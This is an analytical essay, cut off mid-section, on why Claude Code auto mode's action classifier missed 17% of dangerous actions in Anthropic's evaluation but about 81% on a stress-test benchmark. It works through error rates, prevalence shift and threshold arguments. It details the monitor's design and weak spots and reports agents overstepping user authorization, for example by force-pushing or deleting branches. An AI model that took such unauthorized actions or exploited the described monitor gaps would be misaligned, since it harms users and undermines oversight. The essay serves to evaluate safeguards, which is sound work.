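# Does prevalence shift explain why an action classifier misses more on a stress test than in production?

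## The two measurements and what each rate is a fraction of

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs shell commands and calls outside services on a user's behalf. Some of these actions can do irreversible damage. The usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky step, but this works poorly because people who face dozens of prompts a day stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). An action classifier is a second model that reads each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it in the user's place. It should block dangerous actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user authorized, and each one it allows is a miss.

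Claude Code has had an action classifier since March 2026, as part of a setting called auto mode. Since August, new sessions on individual and team subscriptions start in auto mode unless the user has chosen another setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Two teams measured how often the classifier misses. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% on dangerous actions from its employees' sessions. Ten days later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a rate nearly five times as high, 81%, on a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

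One obvious possible explanation is prevalence, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Dangerous actions are presumably rare in everyday use, but they made up more than half of the benchmark. Whether that difference could matter depends on what each percentage is a fraction of, which is easy to misread in the published accounts.

### How the classifier decides

Most of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. It also allows commands the user has already approved by rule, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Claude Code also allows writes and edits to files inside the project directory, because the user can review them later through version control. All of these are unreviewed actions, which the system runs by design without consulting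 a model. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, edits in the working directory still skip the classifier unless they touch a path on a protected list.

The classifier reviewed the remaining actions: shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools, subagent launches, and file operations outside the project. In spring 2026 it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. In the first, the model was instructed to err on the side of blocking and answered yes or no in a single token. If it didn't flag the action, the action ran. Otherwise, the same model received the same input with a different final instruction, reasoned through the case, and decided whether to block the action.

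The system therefore blocks an action only if the fast filter and then the reasoning stage both flag it. The reasoning stage can clear actions that the filter flagged, but it can't catch dangerous ones that the filter let through. It reduces the number of benign actions the system blocks, which is its purpose, but any dangerous action it clears is an additional miss.

The classifier's input matters as much as its reasoning. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's prose and all tool outputs, so the agent's prose can't sway the classifier's decision and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. In exchange, Anthropic accepts that if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up.

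As written, the instructions on authorization are strict. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the human. Each retry of a blocked command adds an action to the count, which affects any rate calculated per action.

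### The rates

Set each action's true status against the classifier's decision and there are four possible outcomes. The table of the four counts is a confusion matrix. Here is one with invented numbers, for an agent that proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 10 | 980 | 990 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

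Every rate in the dispute over auto mode is one of these counts divided by one of these totals.

| Rate | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR) | dangerous actions allowed / all dangerous actions | 2/10 = 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | benign actions blocked / all benign actions | 10/990 = 1.0% |
| Precision | dangerous actions blocked / all blocked actions | 8/18 = 44% |
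| False omission rate | dangerous actions allowed / all allowed actions | 2/982 = 0.2% |
| Prevalence | dangerous actions / all actions | 10/1,000 = 1% |

The FNR and the false omission rate have the same numerator, the two misses, and people often confuse them. Here, one dangerous action in five gets through, but only about one allowed action in five hundred is dangerous, so the two rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. The FNR and the FPR each use one row of the matrix, so each denominator contains only one class. Precision and the false omission rate each use one column, which mixes the two classes.

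Medicine uses other names for the same quantities. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines sensitivity as the probability that a person with the disease tests positive. The FNR is 1 minus sensitivity, and the paper's "positive predictive value" is precision.

These rates depend partly on which dangerous actions make up the ten, which the matrix does not show. They might be ten attempts to wipe a production database, or ten deletions of a colleague's old branch that looks much like the user's own. The kinds of action in a class and their proportions are called its case mix. This term too comes from medicine, where *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that the severity of disease among a study's patients affects the sensitivity the study finds. Two evaluations can use the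 same formula for the FNR and still measure different things, because the actions in their top rows differ.

### Anthropic's evaluation

Anthropic ran the classifier on three datasets. The first had 10,000 real tool calls that its employees' agents made in Claude Code. The second had 52 real "overeager" actions, Anthropic's term for steps an agent takes to try to help that the user would not have approved. The third had 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as sending credentials to an outside address. Many of these attempts were obfuscated.

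| Dataset | Size | Rate | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real internal tool calls | 10,000 | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | FNR | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | FNR | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The two right-hand columns show the tradeoff between the stages. The reasoning stage released about 95% of the benign actions that the fast filter had flagged, but it also released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions, which raised the FNR from 6.6% to 17%.

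Missing 17% of 52 actions means about nine misses, and the whole "production" side of the comparison depends on those nine or so decisions. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure is probably an average over several runs.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action, or in which someone or something flagged it afterwards. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each entry requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label the attempt. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may bias the rate. Before scoring the classifier on these actions, Anthropic had also used them to tune the fast filter and to compare designs, including the choice to hide the agent's prose and the tool outputs. A classifier usually does somewhat better on examples that shaped it than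 on new ones, so its miss rate on new actions may be slightly higher than 17%.

Anthropic still calls 17% "the honest number", and that is fair compared with the 5.7% on synthetic leaks. The company found that in most of the misses, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server.

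The 0.4% and the 17% come from different datasets, so they don't belong to a single confusion matrix. The first dataset stands in for the benign row, and the second contains only dangerous actions. Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, and the 52 are not a count of the dangerous actions among them. So nobody can calculate precision, the false omission rate or prevalence from the published numbers. Dividing 52 by 10,000, for example, would not give the prevalence of dangerous actions at Anthropic.

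### The benchmark

Ji and colleagues built their benchmark, AmPermBench, around requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its tasks come from DevOps, the work of deploying and running software, and cover four families: canceling jobs, restarting services, cleaning up artifacts (the files that builds and experiments leave behind) and cleaning up branches. Each family combines four levels of specificity in the wording, four levels of blast radius (how much the operation could affect) and two levels of risk (a development or a production environment), for 32 prompts per family and 128 in all.

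AmPermBench tests much the same situations as Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block. Those examples include an agent that deletes remote branches after a vague "clean up old branches", and one that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned users that the classifier may let risky actions pass when the user's intent is ambiguous.

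The benchmark's answer key for each prompt lists the objects the agent may change, the objects it must leave alone, and a protected subset that it should never touch. In the simplest job-cancellation task, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave alone a shared job and job-dev-4812-s, which has the same ticket number. The broader prompts authorize three jobs. The key stays the same across the four levels of specificity, so vaguer wording never widens what the agent may do. An action that reaches an object outside the authorized set is dangerous by definition, regardless of how much anyone would have minded.

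In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) condensed the key into eight short statements. Each specifies the permitted environment and owner, plus either a software component or a list of protected branches. One statement permits the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belong to the user alex and to the component auth. The original requests often omit such conditions.

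Ji and colleagues then ran each prompt once, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and auto mode switched on, in a simulated environment with stand-ins for the real command-line tools. The agent produced 253 state-changing actions, and the benchmark counts only these, not reads or searches. Anthropic's 10,000 were tool calls in general, so the two benign classes contain different kinds of actions, and comparing the two FPRs requires as much caution as comparing the two FNRs.

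The model Claude Opus judged each of the 253 actions against the answer key. To check the judge, a human independently labeled 50 of the actions and agreed with it on 44. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. When Ji and colleagues flipped the six disputed labels, the FNR fell only from 81.0% to 79.6%.

That check is a bit generous, since six disagreements in 50 would suggest about 30 in the full set of 253. If 30 labels were wrong, all in the way that most inflates the FNR, correcting them would still leave an FNR of about 69%, so judging errors cannot bring 81% close to 17%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark with 69 task families, replaced the model judge with scripts that compare the environment before and after each run, though it tested the agents' own behavior and not the classifier.

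These are the results, first for all 253 actions and then for the 160 that the classifier reviewed:

| | All: blocked | All: allowed | Reviewed: blocked | Reviewed: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 27 | 115 | 27 | 64 |
| Benign | 22 | 89 | 22 | 47 |

The system allowed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions, which gives the FNR of 81.0%. Since several actions can come from one prompt and resemble each other, Ji and colleagues resampled whole prompts to compute the 95% confidence interval, which was 73.8% to 87.4%. The FNR ranged by task type from 53% on job cancellation to 93% on artifact cleanup. Of the 253 actions, 142 were dangerous, a prevalence of 56%.

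The other 93 actions, 37% of the total, were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Fifty-one were dangerous and 42 were benign. Because the system could not block any of them, the dangerous ones count as misses and the benign ones as correctly allowed. Excluding them lowers the FNR to 70.3% (64/91) and raises the FPR from 19.8% to 31.9% (22/69).

Both versions of the FNR are legitimate. The 81.0% applies to a user running the whole system on tasks like these, while the 70.3% covers only the actions the classifier evaluates. Anthropic broke its results down by classifier stage, so the 70.3% is the closer counterpart to its 17%, though it is still about four times as high.

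Auto mode blocked 49 actions on this benchmark, of which 27 were dangerous, so its precision was 55%. It allowed 204, of which 115 were dangerous, so its false omission rate was 56%. Blocked actions were therefore no more likely to be dangerous than allowed ones.

These figures describe the product as of April 2026. In November, Yang and colleagues published a rerun of the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier and a newer agent. They took the labels from the answer key, without a model judge, and counted only actions that reached the classifier, so their result should be compared with the 70.3%. The classifier missed 13 of 24 dangerous actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%). When they resubmitted the same 24 dangerous actions twice, it missed 10 and then 16. With so few actions, it is hard to tell how much the classifier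 has improved, if at all, but its miss rate on these tasks is still far above 17%.

### What "production" means in the 17%

The abstract of *Measuring the Permission Gate* compares the 81% with a "17% false negative rate on production traffic", which it attributes to Anthropic. That description is imprecise, because the 17% comes from the 52 curated actions. The rate Anthropic measured on real traffic was the 0.4% FPR, and that traffic came from its own staff. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents (2026)*, a later paper on limiting what agents may do, correctly ties the 17% to a curated set of 52 overeager actions.

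The 17% miss rate was measured on 52 actions, all of them dangerous, so prevalence within the set was 100%, against 56% in the benchmark. How common dangerous actions are in Anthropic's real traffic appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Describing the rate as "17% on production traffic" is a small slip, but it suggests that errors were counted in a stream of ordinary actions, nearly all of them benign, and may lead readers to suspect that the low prevalence of danger contributed to the low miss rate.

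Anthropic has since published other miss rates, which also vary with the test set. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers planted one clearly dangerous command in each tester's session, and auto mode missed 11% of those commands. On synthetic attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research designed to defeat the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic cautions against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and the same caution would also apply to most of the figures in this dispute.

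Ji and colleagues say their rate and Anthropic's are not directly comparable, advise against extrapolating theirs to production, and attribute the gap to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". By workload they mean the kind of task, in this case requests that leave unclear what is permitted. Their explanation does not involve prevalence.

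## Testing whether chance or prevalence alone could produce the gap

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be well above or below it. This makes chance the first explanation to test. Prevalence changes several of the figures people quote for a classifier, but not the FNR.

### Chance

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates compatible with an observed proportion. For nine misses in 52, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. The benchmark's interval of 73.8% to 87.4% comes from resampling whole prompts. The Wilson formula treats all 142 dangerous actions as independent, but it gives a similar range of 73.7% to 86.6%.

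The Wilson interval for the 70.3% on reviewed actions is about 60% to 79%, still far above 30%. If the true miss rates were equal, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a million comparisons.

The interval for Anthropic is approximate because the company's rates may be averages over several runs, as the fast filter's 6.6% suggests. Averaging reduces the effect of the classifier's own inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from having only 52 actions. Those 52 are also not a random sample of all the dangerous actions at Anthropic, because somebody had to notice each one. The confidence interval assumes random sampling, so it doesn't account for this bias.

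### Why prevalence cannot change the false negative rate

Let X be everything the system can use when it classifies an action: the user's messages, the earlier tool calls and the proposed action itself. Y is the action's true status, dangerous or benign. P(Y) gives the prevalence, and P(X | Y) describes what the actions in each class look like. In a pure prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Dangerous actions become more or less common, but each class still contains the same kinds of actions in the same proportions.

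Researchers often produce such a shift on purpose. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of sampling a dataset by class. Discarding nine in ten of the benchmark's dangerous actions at random would lower prevalence from 56% to about 11%. Roughly 14 dangerous actions would remain, and the system would on average have allowed 11 or 12 of them, so the expected miss rate would still be 81%. The discarding has to be random, because removing the dangerous actions that were easiest to catch would change what a typical dangerous action looks like as well as lowering prevalence.

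The general proof is short. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, defines the shift by a condition on sets: for any set of feature values, the probability that a member of a given class falls in that set is the same in both datasets. Let A be the set of inputs that the system allows, P the distribution in production and Q the distribution in the stress test. Then:

1. The FNR in the stress test is Q(X ∈ A | Y = dangerous), because a miss is a dangerous action whose input lies in A.
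2. This equals P(X ∈ A | Y = dangerous), because the condition holds for every set, including A.
3. And P(X ∈ A | Y = dangerous) is the FNR in production.

Repeating the same steps for blocked inputs in the benign class shows that the FPR cannot change either. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) draws the same conclusion about a classifier's true and false positive rates. The proof holds even for a poor classifier, as long as the classifier and its threshold are the same on the stress test and in production.

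A language model may give different answers to the same input, so A is not strictly a fixed set. We can replace A with a function a(x), the probability that the system allows input x. The FNR is then the average of a(x) over the dangerous actions, and if their distribution is the same in both datasets, so is the average. Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, proves a theorem about averages of this general kind. The argument also covers unreviewed actions, because a(x) is 1 for an edit inside the project directory.

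Adding a million benign actions to Anthropic's 52 dangerous ones would leave the miss rate at 17%, because the miss rate is calculated only over dangerous actions. The two test sets also don't fit the theory that a higher share of dangerous actions leads to more misses, since the set with the lower miss rate contained only dangerous actions.

### Prevalence shift and its relatives

The idea of prevalence shift is older than AI agents and has many names. Tasche credits Amos Storkey with the term "prior probability shift". Storkey wrote the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009), a collection about models used on data that differ from their training data. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the vocabulary. They use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint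 distributions of X and Y in training and in use, and sort the common cases into three types. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call the same phenomenon "label shift" and offer a way to estimate the new prevalence without new labels.

The name "label shift" can mislead because it sounds like a change in how people label things, which is a different problem called concept shift. The table uses the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, with examples for an action classifier.

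| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An evaluator keeps every dangerous action in a log and a random tenth of the benign ones |
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Users request more branch cleanups and fewer bug fixes, while the rules on authorization stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | An evaluator relabels the same actions under a stricter idea of authorization |

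Only prevalence shift guarantees a constant false negative rate (FNR). Under covariate shift, the dangerous class may contain more actions that are hard to classify. Under concept shift, actions that used to count as correctly allowed may count as misses, even though the classifier's outputs haven't changed.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the type of shift one should expect to the direction of causation. A disease causes its symptoms, so it can become more common while each patient looks much as before, and prevalence shift is a natural model. In card fraud, causation runs the other way, because the activity on the account determines whether there is fraud. An action classifier resembles the fraud case, because an action is dangerous due to what it does and what the user said. If danger is more common in a benchmark than in everyday coding, that is because agents receive different requests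 or respond to them differently, so the kinds of dangerous action will probably differ too.

González and colleagues describe an example from ecology in which the makeup of a class changes along with its prevalence. Researchers who count plankton in photographs often group many species into a few broad classes. When a class grows, it is often because one species in it has become more common, so the typical member of the class changes too. If the researchers labeled each species separately, only a prevalence shift among species would remain. Reweighting one dataset to match another relies on the same idea.

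Prevalence and the miss rate can rise together without prevalence causing the misses. A benchmark designer who puts many forbidden objects next to the permitted ones makes dangerous actions both more common and harder to spot, but only the greater difficulty raises the miss rate. If the designer then added harmless actions to the finished benchmark until only one action in a thousand was dangerous, the classifier would still miss the same share of the dangerous ones.

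### The rates that do move

Other measures of a classifier do depend on prevalence, some very strongly. For example, a classifier with Anthropic's published FNR of 17% and FPR of 0.4% might screen 100,000 actions. The share that is dangerous could be 0.1%, an invented figure for everyday use, or 56%, as in the benchmark.

| Per 100,000 actions | 0.1% dangerous | 56% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, blocked | 83 | 46,480 |
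| Dangerous, allowed (misses) | 17 | 9,520 |
| Benign, blocked | 400 | 176 |
| Benign, allowed | 99,500 | 43,824 |
| FNR | 17% | 17% |
| FPR | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 17% | 99.6% |
| False omission rate | 0.017% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

(The precision of 17% in the first column matches the FNR by coincidence.)

Precision rises from 17% to nearly 100% even though the classifier treats each kind of action the same way. When dangerous actions are rare, even a tiny FPR across 99,900 benign actions produces more mistaken blocks than the 83 correct ones. At 56% prevalence, there are fewer benign actions to block by mistake and hundreds of times as many dangerous ones to block correctly.

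Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, moves in the opposite direction. It is also nearly useless at low prevalence, since a system that allowed everything would be 99.9% accurate in the first case and score higher than the classifier. F1 combines precision with the share of dangerous actions caught, which is 1 minus the FNR, so it rises and falls with precision. If the 100,000 actions are one day's work at a large company, daily misses rise from 17 to 9,520. Prevalence therefore strongly affects how much harm gets through, even though it does not affect the FNR.

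Precision and the false omission rate change with prevalence because each is calculated over a mix of dangerous and benign actions. Suppose a pattern, such as deleting a branch picked by name similarity, is ten times as common among dangerous actions as among benign ones. By Bayes' theorem, an action with that pattern has about a 1% chance of being dangerous when prevalence is 0.1%, and a 93% chance when prevalence is 56%.

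*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows the same arithmetic in a test for prostate cancer based on PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland. Of 2,162 men, 499 had clinically significant cancer. The test caught 98% of them but also flagged 84% of the men without it, so only 26% of the positive results were correct. The paper then considers two hypothetical groups of 2,162 men, one with 10 cases and the other with 1,000. The test should still catch 98% of the cases in each group, but the share of positive results that are correct would be about 0.5% with 10 cases and 50% with 1,000.

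Confusing the FNR with the false omission rate can easily make prevalence appear to affect "the miss rate". The false omission rate is easier to collect in production because a team can sample actions that ran, label them and count the dangerous ones without finding out what share of all dangerous actions it has captured. For the classifier in the table, the team would find that 0.017% of allowed actions were dangerous in production and 18% on the stress test. A report that called both figures the miss rate would make the classifier look a thousand times worse on the stress test, even though it had not changed.

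That mistake does not explain the auto mode figures, because both teams divided misses by dangerous actions.

### What both error rates show together

If the benchmark differed from Anthropic's data only in prevalence, both of the classifier's error rates would be the same on each. Of the benchmark actions it reviewed, the classifier would have missed about 15 of the 91 dangerous ones and blocked at most one of the 69 benign ones. It actually missed 64 dangerous actions and blocked 22 benign ones.

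Both evaluations of auto mode have labels for the actions they score, so we can compare their error rates directly to test whether chance or prevalence alone could produce the gap. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, points out that without labels in the new data, nobody can tell prevalence shift from covariate shift.

A higher threshold, which makes the classifier require more suspicion before it blocks an action, could explain a higher FNR but not a higher FPR alongside it. Raising the threshold only turns blocks into permissions, for benign actions as well as dangerous ones, so the FNR can only rise or stay the same and the FPR can only fall or stay the same. This also holds for a threshold that a developer chose with a particular prevalence in mind.

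Youden's J helps distinguish a change of threshold from a loss of discrimination. It is the share of dangerous actions blocked minus the share of benign actions blocked, or 1 minus the FNR minus the FPR. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that blocks at random scores 0. J does not depend on prevalence because neither error rate does. The table compares the gap over auto mode with three cases in which something like a threshold moved.

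| Change | FNR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA density cutoff raised from 0.08 to 0.15 | 2% → 28% | 84% → 43% | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Auto mode's reasoning stage added to the fast filter | 6.6% → 17% | 8.5% → 0.4% | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Benchmark tasks in production instead of development | 88% → 75% | 9% → 35% | 0.03 → −0.09 |
| Anthropic's datasets to the benchmark's reviewed actions | 17% → 70% | 0.4% → 32% | 0.83 → −0.02 |

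In the first three rows, one error rate rises while the other falls. Adding the reasoning stage has the same effect as raising a threshold, because that stage can only release actions the filter has flagged. It changed both error rates a lot but hardly changed J. The third row compares the benchmark's two risk levels. When the task concerned a production environment, the classifier blocked more dangerous actions but also more benign ones, and it did not get better at telling them apart.

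Both rates rise in the last row, which neither a prevalence shift nor a moved threshold can produce, even together. The actions, the standard for calling them dangerous, or the classifier must therefore have changed. Ji and colleagues note that the classifier is proprietary and may change between versions, so nobody outside Anthropic can fully rule out a change to it. But such a change is unlikely to explain a collapse this large, since the two evaluations appeared only ten days apart.

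J is −0.02 because the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 32% of the benign ones. Over the whole set, it was no better at identifying which actions the user had authorized than blocking 31% of them at random would have been.

### How far to trust the comparison

The samples are small, but sampling error alone can't explain a gap this large. Even if Anthropic's true FNR were 30%, the top of its interval, J would still be 0.70. On the benchmark's reviewed actions, the 95% interval for J is roughly −0.17 to 0.12, or somewhat wider after allowing for similar actions from the same prompt. So the classifier may have had a little skill on the benchmark, but its J there was far below 0.70.

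More seriously, Anthropic's two rates come from different datasets. The J of 0.83 was calculated from 52 overeager actions and thousands of ordinary tool calls, most of which probably looked nothing like them. Telling those two groups apart is easier than telling a permitted deletion from a forbidden one in the same directory. J would probably be lower if the benign actions resembled the dangerous ones.

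Part of the rise in the FPR also comes from which actions are counted. The benchmark leaves out reads and searches, which are benign and almost never blocked, while Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 calls include them. Adding them to the benchmark would lower its FPR. But the benchmark would need about 5,500 benign actions, or 43 in each of the 127 completed sessions, for its 22 wrongly blocked actions to give an FPR of 0.4%. The sessions lasted under three minutes on average, so the missing reads and searches are unlikely to account for the whole rise.

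Retries also inflate the FPR. When auto mode blocked a legitimate service restart, the agent often tried again with separate commands, and each new block counted as another false positive. But leaving out the service restarts barely changes the result. The classifier still blocked 9 of the roughly 30 other benign actions reviewed.

The classifier could have some skill on particular tasks even with a J near zero for the whole benchmark. The counts for the four task families, which here cover all 253 actions, differ a good deal.

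| Task | Dangerous actions allowed | Benign actions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job cancellation | 17 of 32 (53%) | 6 of 57 (11%) | 0.36 |
| Branch cleanup | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.03 |
| Service restart | 3 of 4 (75%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | −0.08 |
| Artifact cleanup | 78 of 84 (93%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | −0.18 |

(For service restarts, Ji and colleagues print an FPR of 29.5%, which is 13 divided by all 44 actions and not by the 40 benign ones.)

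The two negative values mean little, because each depends on a class with only four actions. Job cancellation is the only task on which the whole system clearly did better than chance, and most of that success came from actions the classifier never saw. The agent made 42 edits to files inside the project, 40 of them benign. Auto mode allowed all 42 without review, so the 40 benign edits count as correct decisions. On the remaining actions, the classifier allowed 15 of 30 dangerous ones and blocked 6 of 17 benign ones. This gives a J of about 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

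## Ways in which base rates can still move a measured false negative rate

The proof that prevalence leaves the false negative rate (FNR) unchanged assumes that the classifier, its threshold and the accuracy of the labels stay the same. In practice, a change in prevalence can alter any of these. A developer may choose a lower threshold where dangerous actions are common, either to minimize the harm from errors or to keep precision steady. The person or model judging the actions may apply a different standard as dangerous actions become rarer or more common. Even if label accuracy stays the same, labeling errors distort the measured FNR most when dangerous actions are rare.

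Mislabeling benign actions as dangerous or choosing a different threshold would leave the miss rate on a benchmark full of dangerous actions equal to or below the rate in production. Drifting standards usually have the same effect, although experiments on people have also found the reverse. Auto mode's miss rate was higher on the stress test than in production.

### Setting the threshold by prevalence

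Suppose an action has probability q of being dangerous. Allowing it costs, on average, q times the cost of a miss. Blocking it costs 1 − q times the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is therefore cheaper when q is greater than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/101, or about 1%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the rule that also accounts for the value of correct decisions.

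This cutoff doesn't depend on prevalence, but q does. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an action is dangerous are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such an action is among dangerous actions than among benign ones. So the developer should block when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p)/p.

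The rarer dangerous actions are, the more evidence it takes to justify blocking one. Flores and colleagues use the same arithmetic to convert a probability from one setting to another. For example, a classifier with accurate probabilities might give an action a 90% chance of being dangerous on a test set where 56% of actions are dangerous. In production, where only 0.1% are, the same action would have a 0.7% chance. With the 1% cutoff, the developer should block the action on the test set and allow it in production.

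The effect on the error rates can be enormous. Suppose the classifier gives each action a suspicion score. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and dangerous scores follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. The likelihood ratio at score s is then e^(2s − 2), and the cheapest threshold is

t = 1 + ½ ln[(1/100) × (1 − p)/p].

| Prevalence | Cheapest threshold | FNR | FPR |
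|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 56% | −1.42 | 0.03% | 92% |

The two score distributions are the same in both rows, but the FNR falls from 56% to almost nothing because the developer lowers the threshold. If the developer left the threshold at 2.15, the FNR would be 56% at either prevalence, though at 56% prevalence the expected loss would be about 74 times as high as at the best threshold.

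Health authorities make this kind of adjustment. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, one of which catches more infections but gives more false alarms. Switching to the more sensitive test would produce about 38 extra false positives for each extra infection found in the United States, where about 5% of people were infected, but only 1.5 in Ivory Coast, where 55% were. In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration raised the more sensitive test's cutoff from six spots to eight, accepting more misses in a country where the infection is uncommon.

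Auto mode has no numerical threshold that users can see. The nearest equivalents are the wording of the classifier's instructions and the reasoning stage. Anthropic's published error rates show how the value of the reasoning stage depends on prevalence.

| Effect of the reasoning stage per 100,000 reviewed actions | 0.1% dangerous | 56% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions released | 8,092 | 3,564 |
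| Additional misses | 10 | 5,824 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reasoning stage is worth having only when fewer than about 0.8% of reviewed actions are dangerous. That figure is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 actions. Anthropic also tried to reduce the remaining misses by rewording the instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt. The miss rate may therefore be 17% rather than 6.6% partly because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use.

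Tuning the classifier for the base rate can't explain why its false negative rate was even higher on the benchmark than in production. Ji and colleagues tested the product as Anthropic shipped it, with both stages in place. Re-tuning it for a setting where 56% of actions are dangerous would have made it block more actions and miss fewer dangerous ones.

### Holding precision constant

A team may care more about precision, the fraction of blocks that are justified, than about total cost, because users lose patience with a tool that keeps stopping legitimate work. If the team adjusts the threshold to keep precision constant, the FNR will depend on prevalence.

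The relationship follows from the confusion matrix. Dangerous actions that the classifier blocks make up p × (1 − FNR) of all actions, and benign actions that it blocks make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision, or PPV for "positive predictive value", is the dangerous part divided by the sum of the two. Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the benchmark's results, a prevalence of 56.1%, a precision of 55.1% and an FNR of 81.0% give an FPR of 19.8%, which matches the value Ji and colleagues reported.

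The identity is well known from research on algorithmic fairness. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova applied it to tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups reoffend at different rates and an imperfect tool is equally precise for both, its FNR, its FPR or both must differ between the groups.

The identity alone doesn't determine which error rate changes. When prevalence rises and precision stays the same, the FPR must rise relative to the share of dangerous actions caught. That could happen through more false alarms or through more misses. The answer comes from the classifier's ROC curve, which is the set of all the pairs of error rates it can reach as its threshold moves. Along such a curve, a lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer misses. Here are the results for the normal distributions in the earlier example, with precision held at 80%:

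| Prevalence | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 62% | 1.1% |
| 56% | 7% | 30% |

Base rates can change the false negative rate if the team sets the blocking threshold to keep 80% of blocks correct. When 1% of actions are dangerous, the team must set the threshold so high that the classifier blocks only the most blatant cases and misses 95% of dangerous actions. When 56% are dangerous, a much lower threshold meets the same target, so the classifier misses a smaller share of them.

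Anthropic has not published a precision target for auto mode, and nobody adjusted the product to reach one on the benchmark. If somebody had, the miss rate there should have been lower. Both error rates were higher on the benchmark than in production. The identity relating precision, prevalence and the error rates allows this, but moving along a single ROC curve cannot raise both.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

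Mislabeling can change the measured FNR even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same. Suppose labelers wrongly mark a share e of the benign actions as dangerous, regardless of what the classifier decided. Each of these actions enters the denominator of the FNR. The classifier rightly allowed almost all of them, so almost all of them also count as misses:

apparent FNR = [p × FNR + e × (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)] / [p + e × (1 − p)].

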